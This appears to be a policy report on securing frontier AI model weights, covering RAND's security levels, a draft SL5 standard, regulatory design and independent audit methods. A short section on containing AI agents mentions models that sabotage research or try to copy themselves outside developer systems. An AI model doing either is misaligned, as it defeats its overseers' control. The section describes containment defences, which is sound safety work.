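No developer can protect a model against everyone, so a security rule has to state which attackers the developer must stop. The usual reference is the scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### The five levels

Each level corresponds to the largest attack that a system should be able to withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
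|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources |

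RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates. A disgruntled researcher has much less money than a syndicate but already has access, so stopping either takes a similar investment. The most capable countries can run more than 100 operations a year of the size listed in the SL4 row, but only a handful of the size listed in the SL5 row. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than SL4. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

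The 38 attack routes behind the scale fall into nine categories. Several are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. Others involve the AI software itself, suppliers, wiretaps, break-ins or recruiting staff. RAND asked experts how likely a single operation using each route would be to succeed against a technology company with ordinary security. They gave criminal syndicates and insiders a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding through bribery. They thought a syndicate had at most a 20 percent chance of planting a job candidate, but gave a top-priority state operation more than 80 percent.

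These are rough averages of opinion about a single attempt. If ten groups each had an independent 20 percent chance of succeeding, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one did. According to RAND's text, eight of the routes are probably feasible only for states, though one of its figures gives "about a dozen". Leaving even one of these open can expose the weights, however well the other routes are closed.

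### Following one copy of the weights

Suppose a developer is preparing to train a model whose weights will fill one terabyte. RAND described a sample system for each security level, and each system includes the controls of the levels below it.

A developer would have to secure its hardware before any weights exist, because an attacker who has tampered with a server may be able to copy whatever later runs on it. At SL3, the developer buys only from suppliers it has reviewed. At SL4, it also has the code inside its devices audited, which RAND found especially difficult for network cards and AI chips. At SL5, it uses only hardware it made itself or hardware recommended by a highly reliable source, such as a national security agency.

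During training, the unfinished weights are on the computing cluster. SL3 requires the developer to keep weights in only a few centrally managed places and bars researchers from making their own copies. This rules out the forgotten backup in the earlier example and gives the security team fewer places to watch. Two people must approve any change to the code that handles the weights, so a spy who has stolen one employee's account cannot weaken that code unnoticed. At SL4, the change must also wait at least 24 hours, in case the spy has stolen two accounts and acts overnight.

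Researchers then want to experiment on the trained model. One option at SL3 lets them run any code on the weights but limits how much data can leave the system. RAND suggests keeping the total below 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which would be 10 gigabytes for this model. It also suggests allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. That would let out up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the size of the weights. Both suggestions could be followed in full only for a model of at least 60 terabytes, so a regulator would have to set the total first and then divide it among the researchers.

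The total should also leave a wide margin. A thief could store each weight less precisely and still have a good model, and even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file. For this model that would be 100 gigabytes, which the 50 researchers could remove in two months.

When the model is ready for customers, the developer copies the weights to another data center. At SL3, several people must approve the copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The developer encrypts the weights for the transfer, so someone who taps the line cannot read them.

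Ordinary encryption is less useful once the copy arrives, because a chip must decrypt the weights to calculate with them. SL4 therefore calls for confidential computing, in which a protected part of the hardware decrypts the weights and runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. A dishonest data center technician who controlled the server around the chip then could not read the weights.

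SL4 also limits the data leaving each installation, using hardware such as low-capacity cables that an intruder cannot reconfigure through software. RAND's example limit is 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that would be 50 gigabytes, or about 34 million tokens a day at four bytes per token. A service that produced 34 billion tokens a day would need about 1,000 separately limited installations, and an attacker who controlled 20 of them could in principle take the whole file in a year. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some thought they would prevent theft with little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

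SL3 requires background checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. SL4 calls for a program like the one for American personnel who work with nuclear weapons, and at SL5 nobody may work with the system alone. Colleagues can also help, since people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of the cases of employees convicted of theft in a Defense Department study that RAND cites. Apparently nobody had in the other cases, so the developer also needs technical controls that work even when nobody suspects the employee.

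Finally, RAND wants two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to hold if all the others fail. If an attacker had a 10 percent chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking all of them would be 1 percent with two independent layers and 0.01 percent with four. But an administrator with power over several layers could defeat them together, so counting layers does not show that they are independent.

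### From a scale to a standard

RAND warned that its sample systems are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so copying them into law would mean using them for a purpose RAND rejected. Someone first has to turn them into requirements that a company can implement and an auditor can check.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for the highest security level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators. The draft builds on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It mostly lists what SL5 would add or change, so a company that already follows the catalog could see what else it would have to do.

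The draft would require the developer to keep its research on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the few systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Staff must move larger amounts on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

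Under the draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the facility. This may be sensible for a voluntary standard, but it would need to change before a government could rely on the draft, because under a binding law the company would be approving its own compliance.

Federal work is at an earlier stage. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems through control overlays, including one for AI developers. In 2026 it released a draft analysis of data center security, SP 800-239, in response to the administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop also lists talks on a standard for SL3, an SL5 overlay and a data center framework from CAISI. Work on these documents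 is under way, but none of them is a binding rule.

Think tanks had been asking for this work. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found that AI data centers had no security standard of their own, and recommended writing one in phases, starting with current best practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats these data centers as a distinct kind of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in them.

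Several controls still have no adequate standard, and in some cases the technology is missing too:

- *Encryption in use.* Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks.
- *Screening training data.* Nobody can yet reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker has doctored. The draft requires developers to isolate outside data until software and people have checked it, but its drafters concede that this may not be enough.
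- *Copying a model through its answers.* A competitor can distill a model without ever touching its weights. A bill introduced on October 22, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have NIST work with industry to define such attacks and write voluntary standards against them. MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no deadline for developing the standards.
- *Training methods.* Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 attack routes and proposed five security levels for these methods, but their framework describes what protection would take and does not prescribe it.

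### Cost, preparation and delay

RAND gives staff numbers for its levels but no total cost in dollars. At SL3, the security team should have at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger. A company with 5,000 employees would need 250. If each cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), the team would cost $125 million, which is more than the company in the earlier worked example would choose to spend on all its security. At SL4, at least ten members of the team must have direct experience with capable state attackers, and finding these people would probably be harder than funding their salaries.

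Some controls also take years to prepare. A developer cannot quickly add shielding to a finished data center, and chip makers need years to design new security features. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described the task force's aim as giving American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. The 2026 draft sets the target at 2028 or 2029. After this preparation, a developer should be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to.

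The loss of research speed is the least certain burden, because the same rule could slow a team seriously or only slightly, depending on how it works. One example is the 24-hour wait for changes to the code that controls access to the weights. A team that makes ten changes, each depending on the result of the last, would wait at least ten days, while a team that could submit all ten together would wait one day.

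RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people need access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or infeasible. Better interfaces could reduce the conflict by letting researchers run experiments without being able to copy the weights. A regulator would learn more from timings of the same experiments with and without such an interface than from another round of expert opinion.

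### Three ways to write a rule

A prescriptive rule specifies the control a company must install, while an outcome-based rule specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. A risk-informed rule, which can take either form, sets stricter requirements for companies whose failure would do more harm. In the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues designed for AI, the standards would combine all three approaches and include protection against state attackers.

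The federal program for chemical plants set 18 performance standards, covering subjects such as perimeter security, cybersecurity, staff background checks and record keeping. The Department of Homeland Security sorted plants into four risk tiers and expected more from those in the higher-risk tiers. A plant could propose fences, patrols or cameras to protect its perimeter. The department could reject a plan for failing to meet the standards, but not merely for lacking a particular measure.

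This flexibility suited an industry in which a small warehouse and a large refinery might hold the same dangerous chemical, but it meant that an official had to judge each plan individually. Plants relied on the department's guidance to learn what it would accept. The department therefore had to keep that guidance current even though it let companies choose their methods, and the cybersecurity section became badly outdated.

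The rules for contractors that hold classified information are mostly prescriptive. A company must appoint a security officer with a clearance, keep classified documents in approved containers, and check at the end of each working day that everything is locked away. An inspector can verify all of this quickly, and a contractor knows what to buy. But the rules depend on the government having already identified and marked the secrets. At an AI developer, a valuable training method might first appear in a chat message between two researchers, before anyone has decided it is a secret.

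AI developers' systems differ from one another and change quickly, as those of chemical plants do. But like classified contractors, AI developers face some attackers that are foreign intelligence services, against which one careless exception can defeat the rest of a developer's security. It therefore makes sense to set fixed rules for controls that are unlikely to go out of date and to require outcomes for the rest.

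Requirements that set fixed numbers need particular care, because the same limit can protect a large model much better than a small one. RAND's sample system for SL5 allows 50 gigabytes to leave the isolated network each month. An attacker who used that whole allowance could take a one-terabyte model in 20 months, but would need 20 years to take a 12-terabyte model. A limit set as a percentage of the model's size would work better, though it would also need revision if developers learned to put the same abilities into much smaller models.

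### One requirement written both ways

Suppose a regulator wants to prevent an employee from stealing a model. A prescriptive rule might be:

Two authorized employees must approve every transfer of model weights out of the storage system, and the system must block any transfer without both approvals.

An outcome-based rule might be:

> No employee acting alone may be able to remove a usable copy of the model weights.

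An auditor could check the prescriptive rule by comparing a sample of the past year's transfers with the approval records, and then asking an employee to attempt a transfer with only one approval. This might take a few days, and another auditor would probably reach the same conclusion. But the company could pass even if 300 people had access to a backup outside the storage system, because the rule covers only transfers from that system.

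The outcome-based rule would make the backup a violation. The auditor would have to look for any way around the controls, including the powers of administrators and the data allowances of researchers, and might hire testers to attempt a theft from an ordinary employee's account. The company would clearly have failed if the testers succeeded, but if they didn't, the auditor would know only that these testers had failed in the time available. The company and the auditor might also disagree about what counts as "usable", such as whether a quarter of the weights would be enough.

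A regulator could adopt both rules, making the outcome the legal duty and two-person approval a minimum requirement for every company. A company that installed the minimum control but left the backup exposed would still violate the legal duty. The regulator could also make the combined rule risk-informed by applying it only to models above a certain level of danger.

### Whether rules breed box-ticking

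Critics of security rules worry that companies will work through a checklist and stop thinking about attackers. RAND partly agrees, warning that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organization's particular needs. But it also warns that a company can follow an overly flexible framework and remain insecure. A vague rule can lead to paperwork just as easily as a detailed one, since a company can respond to either by writing another policy.

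The theft of data from LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, gives some support to both sides. According to RAND, the attack began with a flaw in media software for which a fix had been available for more than two years. Installing updates is a routine task that belongs on a checklist, but this software was on an employee's personal computer, so a checklist that covered only the company's machines would have missed it.

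Checklists are therefore useful, but passing one should not be enough to show that a company is secure. Experts with very different views told RAND that well-implemented basic security is essential, and a regulator can require much of it item by item. Testers should then check the result with realistic attacks. If they reach the weights even though the company meets every item, the law should require the company to fix the weakness, and the regulator should consider adding an item to the checklist. Without that last step, the rules would go out of date, as the chemical plant guidance did.

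A more persuasive objection is that lists of requirements can become too long. If a security team of 250 people spends half its time collecting screenshots for auditors, the company has the equivalent of 125 people protecting it. The regulator should accept records that systems produce automatically, and should drop an old requirement when it adds a better one for the same purpose.

### Keeping agents inside authorized systems

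Many controls against spies also restrict AI agents. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself outside the developer's systems as a distinct insider threat, and they think defenses against it overlap largely with defenses against states. Under their draft, AI models would run research experiments in confined environments away from the weights. But the draft contains no measures specifically against misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues leave those measures to later versions.

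Agents need rules of their own. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a one-terabyte file for years does little to stop an agent that can do damage elsewhere by sending a short message. For agents, the destination of a connection matters more than the amount of data. A containment rule should therefore block all outside connections except those the developer has approved for the task.

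A containment duty would also cover what an agent may do inside the company. The developer would give each agent only the permissions its task requires and keep records that the agent cannot alter. A person would have to approve actions with serious consequences, and staff would need a reliable way to stop the agent. These rules should apply during testing too, whether the developer or an outside firm runs the test.

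Developers can partly check a system's isolation in advance. One SL4 measure in RAND's report is to place harmless test software inside the protected system and have it try to reach an outside address. If it succeeds, the isolation has failed, even if the network diagram shows no outside connection. Regular tests of this kind would provide better evidence than a written promise that agents have no internet access.

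The duty would also make agents less useful, since developers sell them partly for their ability to act without constant supervision. An employee who spent one minute approving each of 1,000 routine actions a day would need about 17 hours, and would soon approve everything without reading it. A sensible rule would reserve human approval for a small number of consequential actions and rely on technical limits for the rest.

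### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence of how secure the developers are. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, asserted that no company then met SL3, but cited no audit. The unconfirmed Financial Times report mentioned earlier put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level, which may reflect some progress since then, but neither account can replace an inspection. For training methods, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at the lower levels.

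In their safety frameworks, the companies promise stronger protection as models become more dangerous, but they do not always name a security level. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires "appropriate security controls" during the development of systems that reach its High threshold. An auditor could not tell from the word "appropriate" whether the company must stop a criminal gang or an intelligence service. Anthropic's security standard was more specific, but after the company narrowed it in May 2025, it no longer covered sophisticated insiders and seems to have fallen short of SL3 in that respect.

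It is less clear whether any company could withstand a leading state without government help. RAND expected SL5 to require such help, but its experts disagreed about what would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures could stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful about reaching SL5 but also expect that private efforts may fall short in places.

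Staff vetting is the clearest example, because a company can interview an applicant's references but cannot search intelligence files for contacts with a foreign service. The draft's five sensitivity levels are meant to come as close to government clearances as a private company can, and its drafters ask whether developers will need classified contracts or new legal authority to go further. The chemical program is a precedent, because under it the government checked plant workers' names against its terrorist watch list. Agencies could also warn developers about particular attackers, recommend trustworthy hardware and lend them people who know how foreign services operate. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

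A company acting alone probably cannot stop a leading state that makes stealing its model a top priority. Government help would not guarantee success, since several American intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches. A law could require SL3 now, set a date for SL4, and make developers begin the slow work for SL5, such as planning buildings and negotiating with chip makers. The law should also commit the government to providing the vetting and intelligence that only it can supply, because without them developers could do all of that work and still fail to reach SL5.

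## How an independent audit checks compliance

Suppose the law requires a developer to ensure that no single employee can copy the weights of its best model. The company's managers believe they have done this, and the company has told the government so. An auditor has to find out whether they are right.

### What happened when nobody checked

Many US defense contractors keep sensitive but unclassified military information on their own networks. Their contracts require them to follow NIST security controls, but the Defense Department offices that awarded the contracts had no process for checking that they did. In 2018, the secretary of defense asked the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, to investigate. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) covers ten contractors and reports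 security weaknesses at all nine whose controls the auditors tested.

At least seven of the nine did not consistently require multifactor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. Seven allowed weak passwords, and six did not fix known vulnerabilities promptly. Six did not properly protect information on removable media. Three gave staff access they did not need for their jobs, and three did not produce and review reports of system activity. An AI developer with these last two failings could not know who was able to copy its model weights or whether anyone had.

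A system administrator at one contractor said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses. Officials at another thought that strong physical security made it unnecessary. These people had convinced themselves that a control they had agreed to did not matter much in their case, and the department had not sent anyone to challenge them.

The inspector general did not choose the nine contractors at random from the 12,075 with contracts worth $1 million or more, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for the whole group. The audit also had no comparison group of contractors that the department had already been checking. But all nine failed, which is hard to attribute to chance, and the department could not say how many other contractors had the same problems. The department later created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program,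 which requires outside assessments for some contracts.

### Scope and standard

The auditor and the developer first have to agree on what the claim covers. "The weights" could mean one finished model on one cluster, or every copy of every version, including unfinished ones. "Employee" should include contractors, the cloud provider's technicians, and any AI agent that works with an employee's permissions. If the developer wants to exclude a system, the auditor should record the exclusion and the reason in the audit report.

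A narrow scope can produce a true finding that misleads. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part examined and wrong about the company. They describe four ways it can happen, and all four could affect the claim about copying:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known model, while a more dangerous internal version sits on a less protected server.
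- The auditor tests the website through which customers use the model and finds it well defended, but the weights are in storage that the website's defenses do not cover.
- The settings change after the audit, so the conclusion describes a system that no longer exists.
- Each part is safe but the combination is not. One permission lets an employee create accounts and another lets an employee approve transfers. Somebody with both could invent a colleague and use that account to give the second approval.

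For these reasons, they want auditors to judge the company as a whole. They define frontier AI auditing as two tasks. The auditor verifies the developer's safety and security claims (here, that the statement about copying is true). The auditor also evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards, such as the law and good industry practice. These standards might require more than the company has claimed.

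*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses a narrower exercise, the compliance review, in which an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough is a separate exercise, which the paper calls an adequacy review. The paper mainly covers reviews that companies commission voluntarily, as Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to do by May 2025, but much of its practical advice would also suit a legal audit.

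One piece of that advice is to turn broad commitments into controls, each of which an auditor can mark as present or absent. The claim about copying might become:

| Control | In place? |
|---|---|
| Two people must approve every transfer of weights | Yes / No |
| Nobody can approve their own request | Yes / No |
| No administrator can change these rules alone | Yes / No |
| A register lists every copy of the weights | Yes / No |
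| Any attempt to get around the approvals alerts the security team | Yes / No |

An auditor could instead grade the commitment as the company wrote it, which is cheaper but leaves more room for argument. Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each process on a five-step maturity scale, but think this probably goes beyond a compliance review. They accept that a list of controls costs money to write and can become too rigid. A list can also leave gaps, just as the two-person rule didn't cover the forgotten backup, so the auditor should also test the original claim.

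### The access agreement

Before the audit starts, the company and the auditor sign an agreement about what the auditor may see, where the auditor may keep it, and who settles disputes. Brundage and colleagues want quick mediation so that a company cannot use up the audit's time by arguing over each request. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do.

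The company has good reason to be careful, because an audit creates a new target for spies. By the end, the auditor's files will show where the weights are, who can reach them and which defenses are weak. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into a small audit firm than into the developer. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure is for third parties in general and does not show how often auditors were to blame, but auditors carry the same kind of risk.

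Other industries have ways to reduce the risk of giving auditors access to secrets. The company can vet the auditors, have them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room, and record every file they open. It can also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. In company mergers, a "clean team" can study a rival's secrets only if its members stay out of decisions those secrets could influence. Each measure slows the work, and dividing it too finely could stop the auditors from noticing that two permissions, each harmless alone, are dangerous together.

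Without access to the weights, an auditor can check the claim that no single person can copy the model by using access records, system settings and a harmless file stored under the same protections. The auditor's own account also needs checking, because an account with broad powers to inspect the storage system could let one person copy the model.

Homewood and colleagues think the security gained from reviews may outweigh the risk they create. This seems right for a company with a forgotten backup that an auditor would find. It is less clear for a company that has excellent security and hires a careless auditor, so a regulator should set security requirements for auditors as well.

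### Documents, interviews and settings

The auditor starts with documents because they are easy to collect and expose little sensitive information. An organization chart shows who is responsible for the model weights, and a policy describes how transfers are supposed to work. Managers sign a statement that they have told the auditor everything relevant. Homewood and colleagues call organization charts and signed statements structural information. This information shows how the company intends to govern itself, so at this stage the auditor knows only that the company has a rule against one person copying the weights alone.

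The auditor checks approval emails and request tickets to see whether staff use the process. The auditor might find 200 transfers of model weights in the past year and 200 tickets, each with two names on it. The auditor then does a walkthrough, watching an engineer carry out a transfer. This may show that the second approver clicks "yes" on a phone within seconds, without opening the request.

Interviews can reveal undocumented practices. For example, an engineer might mention that when the storage server fails at night, the person on duty restarts it in a maintenance mode that skips the approvals. The policy doesn't mention this mode because the people who wrote it didn't know the mode existed.

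Staff may also keep quiet. Homewood and colleagues write that employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Employees whose shares will be worth more after the next release also have a financial reason to say little. Private interviews, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a clear statement from management that staff may talk to the auditor all help. Employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have not raised with their own managers.

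The auditor then compares all this with the live system's settings. During the Pentagon audit, one contractor turned on multifactor authentication for its network and supplied a screenshot of the new settings. A screenshot is better evidence than a policy, but it shows only the screen the company chose to capture. An auditor who reads the settings directly can also look for exceptions, such as the maintenance mode.

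### Sampling

Some checks take too long to repeat for every account. Suppose 400 accounts can reach the systems that hold the weights, and an auditor needs an hour with each to work out whether its owner could copy them alone. If a share q of the accounts break the rule and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If a fraction q of accounts break the rule and an auditor checks n accounts at random, the chance that every checked account follows the rule is (1 − q)^n. If 5% of accounts break the rule, the auditor needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does.

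| Share of accounts that break the rule | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula assumes a very large number of accounts. With only 400, the auditor is slightly more likely to find a violation, because they never check the same account twice. If 20 of the 400 accounts break the rule, an auditor who checks 59 has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

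The claim that *no* employee can copy the weights is false if even one account allows it. If only one of the 400 accounts breaks the rule, a random sample of 59 has a 15% chance of including it, and the auditor would need to check 380 to reach 95%. Sampling is therefore better for estimating how common a failure is than for confirming that it never happens. Here the auditor should use software to compare the permissions of all 400 accounts, and reserve sampling for matters that need human judgment, such as whether the second approver of a past transfer had read the request.

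Sampling fails if the company chooses what the auditor sees. If the company picks all 59 accounts from the 380 that follow the rule, the auditor will find no violations, and neither would an auditor who checked 300 accounts picked the same way. Letting the auditor pick at random doesn't help if the company has already removed the 20 noncompliant accounts from the list.

This can happen by accident. Suppose the company makes the list from its staff directory, which leaves out contractors, and 15 of the 20 bad accounts belong to contractors. The list now has 385 names, five of them bad. The auditor's 59 random checks have about a 57% chance of finding at least one bad account, although the auditor may believe the chance is 96%.

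The auditor should build the list of people with access from the systems that grant it, compare the list with other records such as the payroll and the storage logs, and choose the sample without telling the company in advance. Even then, somebody at the company usually has to connect the auditor to those systems, and a company determined to deceive could leave some of them out.

### The penetration test

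The auditor then hires testers to try to disprove the claim. They start with an ordinary researcher's account and have six weeks to copy the harmless file out of the storage system without anyone's help. The file must have exactly the same protections as the weights, or the test won't measure how well the weights are protected. Only a few people at the company know about the test, so the security team responds as it would to a real thief.

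This tests the outcome, because the testers may use any weakness they find, even one that is not on the list of controls. Brundage and colleagues point out that good testers combine small weaknesses that each look harmless alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests physical security the same way, with mock attackers who try to get past the guards at nuclear power plants. Using government testers, as in the strictest model from Mitch and colleagues, would bring in people who know how foreign intelligence services work.

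If testers manage to steal the weights, they disprove the claim that no employee could copy them alone, but how much a failed attempt supports the claim depends on the testers' skill. As a hypothetical example, suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that some employee could copy the weights alone, and a 60% chance that the testers would find the way to do it if one exists. If they fail, the chance that a way exists falls to about 29%. If a second, equally capable team using different methods also fails, it falls to about 14%. If the first team had only a 10% chance of finding the weakness, its failure would reduce the chance only from 50% to about 47%. The audit report should therefore state how long the testers had, what access they started with and which methods they were not allowed to use.

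The test also says nothing about two employees working together. The claim doesn't either, but a reader could easily miss that.

### Findings, repair and re-test

Suppose the testers get the file out in nine days, using the maintenance mode the engineer described. The auditor drafts a finding that explains what happened and how serious it is. The company may correct factual errors and add evidence, but should not be able to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to keep the company's objections on record, so later readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

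The company then changes the maintenance mode so that it also needs two people. The testers try the same route again, since the auditor should not accept an email as proof of the change. They also try similar routes, because an engineer who has lost one shortcut may already have built another.

The Pentagon audit shows how large the gap can be between agreeing to fix a problem and fixing it. The inspector general calls a recommendation "resolved" when managers have agreed to act, and "closed" only when auditors have confirmed that they did. When the report came out, 25 of its 49 recommendations were unresolved, 20 were resolved and four were closed. The department's deputy chief information officer had rejected the recommendations to require longer passwords and lock idle accounts sooner, arguing that federal rules did not allow these changes. The inspector general's public listing for the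 audit shows two recommendations as open, including one addressed to the chief information officer.

A law should therefore set a deadline for each repair and require a re-test before anybody marks the finding as closed. A later section covers the penalties the government may impose on a company that misses the deadline.

### The confidential report and the public one

The auditor writes two reports because the people who must act on the findings need details that would help a thief. The confidential report names the server, explains the maintenance mode and describes each step the testers took. Brundage and colleagues would give it to the company's board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Under a binding law, the regulator should always receive it unredacted, since officials need to know what must be repaired before they can enforce the repair.

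The public report might say:

> The auditor examined all known copies of the company's two most capable models between March and June. At the start, an employee acting alone could have copied the weights. The company fixed this weakness in May, and the auditor could not copy the weights in its second test. The audit gives moderate assurance and did not cover the company's overseas data center.

A thief learns very little from this, but customers and competitors learn what the auditor looked at and what was wrong. The sentence about the initial failure matters because companies can usually repair problems before publication. If reports described only the final state, nearly all of them would be favorable, and readers could not tell a careful company from one that had been careless until shortly before publication.

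Homewood and colleagues consider weaker forms of disclosure, including a bare statement that a review took place. Technology companies often advertise a security certificate while keeping the report behind it confidential. This protects secrets well, but a reader can't tell what the certificate covers. If the company writes its own public summary, the auditor should at least confirm that it is fair, as Brundage and colleagues recommend.

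### The four AI Assurance Levels

The "moderate assurance" in the example's public report is the second of the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. The scale measures how much a reader can rely on an audit, not how secure the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's security is terrible.

| Level | Length and access | What a favorable result would mean for the claim about copying | What could still be wrong |
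|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; the model through its software interface, some documents and interviews | The company has a rule against solo copying, and the auditor saw no obvious conflict with it | Staff may not follow the rule |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | The rule worked in the places the auditor tested | An unguarded copy may exist somewhere else |
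| AAL-3, high | Several years; any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | The rule very likely works across the company, and the auditor would probably notice a change | Somebody may have tampered with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, records that reveal tampering | The rule works even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Somebody may have invented an entirely new way to cheat |

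The middle columns show how the auditor's assumptions change. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't actively lying. The contractors left out of the staff directory would be a serious problem at this level. At AAL-3, the auditor can examine everything and follows the company for years, which makes it much harder to keep a system hidden. AAL-4 is meant for situations where each side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

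Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. AAL-3 would require, among other things, a reliable way to account for how a company uses its computing power, so that the company could not train a model in secret.

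AAL-1 is a poor fit for security requirements. At this level, auditors mainly examine one AI system, largely through the kind of interface customers use, and they can't learn from that interface who is able to copy the weights. A law on weight security should therefore start at AAL-2, even for a company whose models are somewhat behind the best. AAL-1 is better suited to testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

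Cost is a weak reason to choose the lower level. The proposal's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. The company in the earlier example spent $104 million a year on security, so an AAL-2 audit would add about 1% to that. The demand on the security staff's time may be a bigger burden than the fee, since the people who must answer the auditor's questions also watch for intruders.

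Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a voluntary review. In the lightest, the reviewer reads only structural documents, at a time the company chooses, and the public learns only that a review took place. The middle version takes place every year and adds staff interviews, a short list of controls and records of procedures. The strongest adds direct evidence from daily work and technical systems. Homewood and colleagues believe leading companies could manage either of the first two for an initial review. The lightest version would be nearly worthless for checking the claim about copying, because an organization chart can't show who is able to move a file. A government could accept the middle version as a first step only if the reviewer also checked the live settings.

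### How far present practice falls short

According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing as they define it did not yet exist at the end of 2025. The closest examples were a few outside assessments, such as METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at AAL-1.

Most outside evaluators could use a model only as a customer would, without seeing its internals or the company's records. Their contracts were confidential and varied by company. Companies did not always name the evaluators or explain their methods, so outsiders could not judge the results. Assessments were also done only once, and companies often updated their systems afterward without giving the evaluators access again.

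An evaluator working under these conditions could not have tested the claim about copying. Security firms already do much of the necessary work in other industries, including penetration tests and reviews of access controls. Anthropic holds an outside certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. AI developers still lack an auditor who combines such checks with knowledge of how AI companies train, copy and use their models, and who reports the result to someone other than the client.

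### How often to audit

If a weakness is equally likely to appear on any day and only an audit would reveal it, it will go undetected for an average of six months under yearly audits and three months under half-yearly ones. Illinois will require a yearly audit, and the FRONTIER Act would add a report at least every six months for the largest developers. A company that released a new model every two months would release about six between yearly audits, each with new copies of the weights and new people working on them.

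Homewood and colleagues suggest one audit a year even in the strongest version of their proposal, because the benefit of more frequent audits may not justify the cost. Frequent audits also tire the staff, and audits on fixed dates encourage people to behave well only for the few weeks around them. If an event such as a planned release triggers the audit instead, staff are careful when the risk is highest. But the company will resist anything that might delay the release, and a long gap between releases would leave problems undiscovered.

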